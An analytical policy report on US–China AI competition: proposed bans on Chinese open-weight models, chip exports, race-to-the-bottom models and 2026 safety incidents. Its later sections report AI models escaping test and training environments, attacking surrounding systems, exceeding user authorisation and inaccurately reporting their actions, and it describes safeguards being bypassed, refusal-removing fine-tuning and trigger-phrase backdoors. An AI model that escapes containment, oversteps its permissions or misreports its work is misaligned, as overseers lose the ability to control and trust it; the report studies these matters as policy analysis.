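The chairmen's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions to the federal bans. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that recipients of federal cybersecurity grants would be barred from spending that money on the models. Companies would disclose where their models came from and list the AI components in their products. The chairmen also want more testing of Chinese models and a national programme for American open-weight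 models.

In response to the investigation, Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, told the committees it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reported that the Trump administration was also considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which could discourage that use without a ban.

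### Whether this is another Huawei

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment from Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supports the chairmen's warning. He says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will always neglect security to save money upfront.

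The comparison exaggerates the cost of switching. Carriers had to buy and install new equipment, while DoorDash can change most of its models almost at once. Airbnb and DoorDash had also never paid a Chinese developer or had a standing contract with one. The chairmen's concern about tracing models is stronger. Anyone can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and build it into another product, and the next customer may not know where it came from. The proposed list of AI components would address that problem directly.

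Future dependence is a more serious possibility. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks Chinese companies are repeating Huawei's method by giving away model weights and selling services around them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, researchers at a Chinese state academy have written of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But to sell those services on a large scale, Chinese cloud companies would need many more chips abroad than Huawei can spare.

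Beijing could also withhold future models from foreign users. Hsu writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models. Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen models while it looked for a replacement, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

### Price, control and customisation

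The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reports that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, explained the company's preference for Qwen over ChatGPT by calling Qwen "fast and cheap". American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when developers provide both over the internet. Uren notes that the chairmen did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself, so Airbnb's actual saving is unknown.

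Price may not be the whole explanation. On rough assumptions of 5,000 tokens per task and $10 per million tokens for an American model, Airbnb's 330,000 daily tasks would cost about $6 million a year, compared with $0.2 million at a thirtieth of the price. For a company of Airbnb's size, $6 million is not a lot. The saving would matter far more to a company like Anysphere, whose product consists largely of model output.

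Open weights also let a company train the model further on its own data, keep customers' information on servers it chooses and decide when to update. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". In their July letter to DoorDash, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published, the chairmen accepted that cost, customisation and a wish not to depend on a few closed suppliers were practical considerations, but wrote that these did not remove the need for safeguards.

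### Security risks shown and feared

The best-documented risk comes from attackers, who can use an open-weight model whether or not Airbnb does. The chairmen cite an assessment that Z.ai's newest open model can build complete software attacks by itself. It normally refuses about 95 per cent of harmful requests, but further work costing an estimated $4,400 cut that to between 3 and 6 per cent. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn. Banning Chinese models from federal contracts would not stop such attacks.

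Chinese models may also pose a risk to the companies that use them. Independent researchers found that some of these models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This matters more for a programming tool than for a chatbot about holiday rentals, but few ordinary programming requests mention such topics.

Hidden sabotage remains a fear. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code only when it sees a certain phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase could easily miss it. Uren finds the chairmen vague about this and argues that undetected flaws are a danger in any AI system, wherever it comes from. That is true, but an American buyer may reasonably worry more about a developer that Beijing can give orders to.

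DoorDash treats everything its models produce as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. These measures should catch a tampered file or a dangerous action, but they would be less useful against a small, deliberate error in otherwise good code. The fear that data will flow to China applies mainly to customers who use a Chinese developer's own service. Airbnb's copies, for example, run on American providers' servers.

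### American open-weight models

A ban would not solve the problem that led companies to Chinese models. When officials discussed restricting open-weight models in July, Silicon Valley pushed back overwhelmingly, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from the same month, argued that open-source software had given American engineers a shared foundation and now underlies most of the internet and many military systems.

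Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published open-weight models, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. One obstacle to better American open models is that OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models customers cannot download, so publishing their best ones would undercut their sales. Nvidia has a better reason to give models away, since anyone who runs them needs chips.

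The chairmen want the government to provide compute and shared testing, and to act as an early customer. They also propose giving American developers lawful access to frontier models for training, which would amount to permitted distillation. Uren supports the idea and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby furiously against it. Such access would probably be the quickest way to improve American open models, but Chinese developers could download those models too. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights, which would cost the government less.

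### Chips abroad and control over them

Washington's other response is to export the whole AI stack. Under an executive order of July 2025, companies can propose full-stack packages and seek federal financing for them. Customers find it hard to switch away from American chips, and the packages are meant to make it hard to switch away from American models too. But a buyer can still download Kimi K3 and run it on the American chips unless the contract forbids it.

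The largest deals so far are in the Gulf. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes the agreements that the Trump administration announced in May 2025. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement includes more than $80 billion of investment between American and Saudi companies. Officials were still working out the security measures that July.

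If the Emirates received 500,000 chips as powerful as the average one Nvidia produced in 2026, the chips would have the computing power of almost 2 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's output that year. They would also be about 8 per cent of Nvidia's production, at a time when American companies cannot get enough chips.

CNAS proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and offering other partners less powerful computing facilities. The Abu Dhabi campus does not fit this plan well, because at full size it would draw several times as much electricity as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre today. It would be big enough for the most advanced training, and whether that training happened there would depend on who ran the campus and which customers they allowed in.

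Chinese developers can gain access to American chips sold abroad, as they do by renting them from data centres in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is meant to stop this, but its licence requirements also cover Brazil. Sixteen months earlier, CNAS had named Brazil as a country the United States should draw closer through a technology partnership.

Strict terms on the sale of American chips may persuade some governments to look for other suppliers. CNAS reports that even close allies have called for computing power that does not depend on the United States, and it suggests technical safeguards that could reassure them about privacy and control. For now they have little choice but to buy American chips, so Washington can probably insist on strict terms without losing many customers, and it should be able to enforce them as long as buyers need new chips every year. Its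 bargaining power will weaken as the stock of chips abroad grows, and if Huawei begins to export in large numbers.

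## Whether a lead makes AI development safer

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a country that is ahead in AI can use some of its lead to work on safety. If Chinese developers are six months behind, an American company can test a new model for three months and still release it first. A company level with its rivals would fall behind if it did the same. Amodei also wants the leading country to be a democracy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him as telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

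Critics reply that trying to get ahead makes everyone less careful. A government that wants a lead urges its companies to go faster, its rival does the same, and both come to see safety rules as a handicap. Kahl and Mitre describe five AI races with China, and this one, which they call a race to the bottom, is the only one they want the United States to avoid.

Both sides could be right. Having a lead may make caution cheaper, while the effort to get one makes caution rarer.

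### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the problem into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, and the team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

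Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. The runner-up has no reason to cut its safety if losing is worth at least as much as winning:

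s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its margin divided by the enmity (s = Δ ÷ e), or complete safety if the margin is at least as large as the enmity. With a margin of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the margin reduces that chance to 60 per cent, which supports Amodei's argument. But halving the enmity also reduces it to 60 per cent.

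Extra rivals usually add to the danger because they leave less room between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
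|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader also takes risks if it knows the runner-up is close. By this logic, the public indices that compare American and Chinese models could add to the danger. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and building trust is one way to reduce enmity.

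The risk also falls when teams differ more in capability, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting safety. In that case, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, since a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

### What the model leaves out

All teams in the model are equally hostile to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The simplification matters for the United States because a leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company. If enmity differs between rivals, the leader has to meet the condition s ≤ Δ ÷ e for each one.

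Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9. The American rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese one allows only 0.33. A bigger lead over China would therefore help until the safety level reached 0.5, the most the American rival allows. If the Chinese rival's enmity were only 0.5, it would allow 0.6, and a bigger lead over China would make no difference because the American rival would already limit the leader to 0.5.

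The margin in the model also comes from luck, so no team does anything to widen it. But the United States tries to widen its lead partly through export controls, which China resents, so the controls could reduce safety even if a larger lead would otherwise improve it. For example, if controls raised the margin from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between countries.

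Finally, the model has one winner and one moment of danger. Real companies release a series of AI systems, so they can learn from accidents that fall short of disaster.

### The case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than safety rules do. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that being first adds more to security than hasty releases take away.

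Abiri addresses whether a lead lasts by citing Arena scores, on which the American advantage shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much compute. Percentages mean little on Arena's scale, but the gap clearly shrank. Abiri adds that the price of using a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years, and that researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

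A temporary lead can still be useful. If a company's nearest Chinese rival is five months behind, the company has time to spend six weeks fixing a dangerous model, even if the rival catches up later. The short lead weakens the case for dropping safeguards permanently, but it also limits how long a company can delay a release without losing its lead.

Abiri's evidence that rules do little harm comes partly from other industries, such as electric cars, where environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. The comparison seems weak, because carmakers usually have years to adapt, while AI companies plan releases in weeks. The harm also depends heavily on the rule, and a fixed testing period is much easier to plan for than an open-ended licensing process.

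The argument also applies more to deregulation than to leadership, because a government can try to stay ahead and still require tests. Abiri finds a similar loosening in China, where regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI in 2023. They kept compulsory security assessments and algorithm filings, partly to enforce political censorship. Federal testing of American companies' models is voluntary, so the democracy is not obviously the more cautious of the two countries.

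### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a very large lead could itself be dangerous. Eric Schmidt had chaired the national commission that in 2021 advised staying two generations ahead in chips. According to the paper, if one country seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the AI, and they would probably sabotage the project before it succeeded.

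The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers. Data centres are easy to attack, and burying a large one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack the data centre or its power plant, and finally turn to missile strikes and wider hostilities.

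To keep such a stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a chatbot service by mistake. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify it. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites would detect it and China would try to stop it.

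Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about how much risk officials might accept in a race. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that leaders afraid of losing an AI race would tolerate a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI.

If they are right, an American lead would be less safe if it were either too small or too large, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the largest possible lead. They still want the United States to compete, for instance by making more of its own chips.

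Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, also consider deterrence promising, because it would slow both sides. But they think it would only delay the most advanced AI, and could lead to war. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 could add to this problem, because it tells officials to help AI companies improve their security, and protection against theft would also make sabotage harder.

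Hendrycks and colleagues like secret sabotage because training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack leaves few signs. But for the same reason, a company whose training run failed because of an ordinary bug might blame China.

### Voluntary testing from June 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough test of whether American companies and officials use the lead for safety. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

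Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this as a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. He attributes it partly to models that had got around their restrictions and partly to Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

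Thirty days is 14 to 25 per cent of a lead of four to seven months. Testing should shorten the lead by less than that, since a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one. It is hard to judge how thorough the tests are, because the government had not published details of the review process as of mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

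### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave selected cyber defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration used export law to impose the ban, ten days after Trump signed an order that avoided compulsory licensing.

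The two sides disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that eight other models could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, China already had everything the ban kept from it. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

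On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

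The filter blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and Anthropic lost about 19 days of sales of its best public model while preparing to list its shares. The American lead seems to have shrunk little, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still more than four months behind when it was released in mid-July. In that sense the United States had time to spare, but it is unclear how much safety it gained.

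Competition may also have cut the suspension short. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets linked the reversal to fears of foreign rivals gaining ground, though officials did not give that reason.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to create a transparent legal process for doing so, and warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt nearly all new models. This doesn't fit the idea that AI companies always use the race to resist regulation, although Abiri shows that Anthropic, too, had asked officials in 2025 to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

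### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security. OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August and delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

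OpenAI's delay improved safety somewhat. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The delay doesn't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI had been working on some of the methods for a long time. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that, in UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

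On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its limits.

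Eight days earlier, a different OpenAI model had got out of an offline training environment and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added more protections.

OpenAI may have narrowed the American lead by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came close to the best American model in October, and a new OpenAI model might have kept the gap wider. The gap widened again in November, so any loss to the United States was temporary. OpenAI itself lost sales and gave its American competitors an opportunity.

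The lead over China probably did not make these delays possible. OpenAI slowed down in August and September, when Chinese models were unusually close, apparently in response to accidents and bad test results. Critics of the race could add that OpenAI tightened security on its training systems only after a break-in. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused. He expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

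That pressure comes largely from other American companies. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. An agreement among American companies would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others, and their lead over China would then limit how long the slowdown could last.

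### Talks with Beijing

Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 called for the largest possible lead in chips, now argues that intense competition makes talks with China essential. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) cites dangers to both countries, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons, military systems that start a conflict by accident, and AI that pursues its own goals.

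American and Chinese officials have achieved little in talks on AI risk so far. Their first meeting devoted to the subject, in Geneva in 2024, produced no significant results. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even that simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

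Sullivan doesn't think the two countries can simply copy nuclear arms control. Inspectors can't count algorithms the way they count missiles, and they can't easily find out everything a model can do. The same model may help a medical researcher and an attacker. Private companies control the technology in the United States. Kahl and Mitre suggest starting by sharing information about AI incidents and safety practices. A Chinese developer could learn from the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, without getting a better model.

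China says it wants responsible AI, but it opposes limits that would hold back its own progress. Abiri quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who in 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing others. At Britain's AI safety summit that year, a Chinese vice-minister said all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI at the April 2025 Politburo session where he told the party to face up to its technological gap.

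The most promising subjects for agreement are therefore those that don't affect who is ahead, such as nuclear weapons and the protocol on non-state actors that the two governments announced in May 2026. A joint slowdown would be much harder to agree on. Compliance would be difficult to check, and Beijing would probably ask for something in return because an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. If it asked for chips, Washington would have to give up part of its lead to get the agreement.
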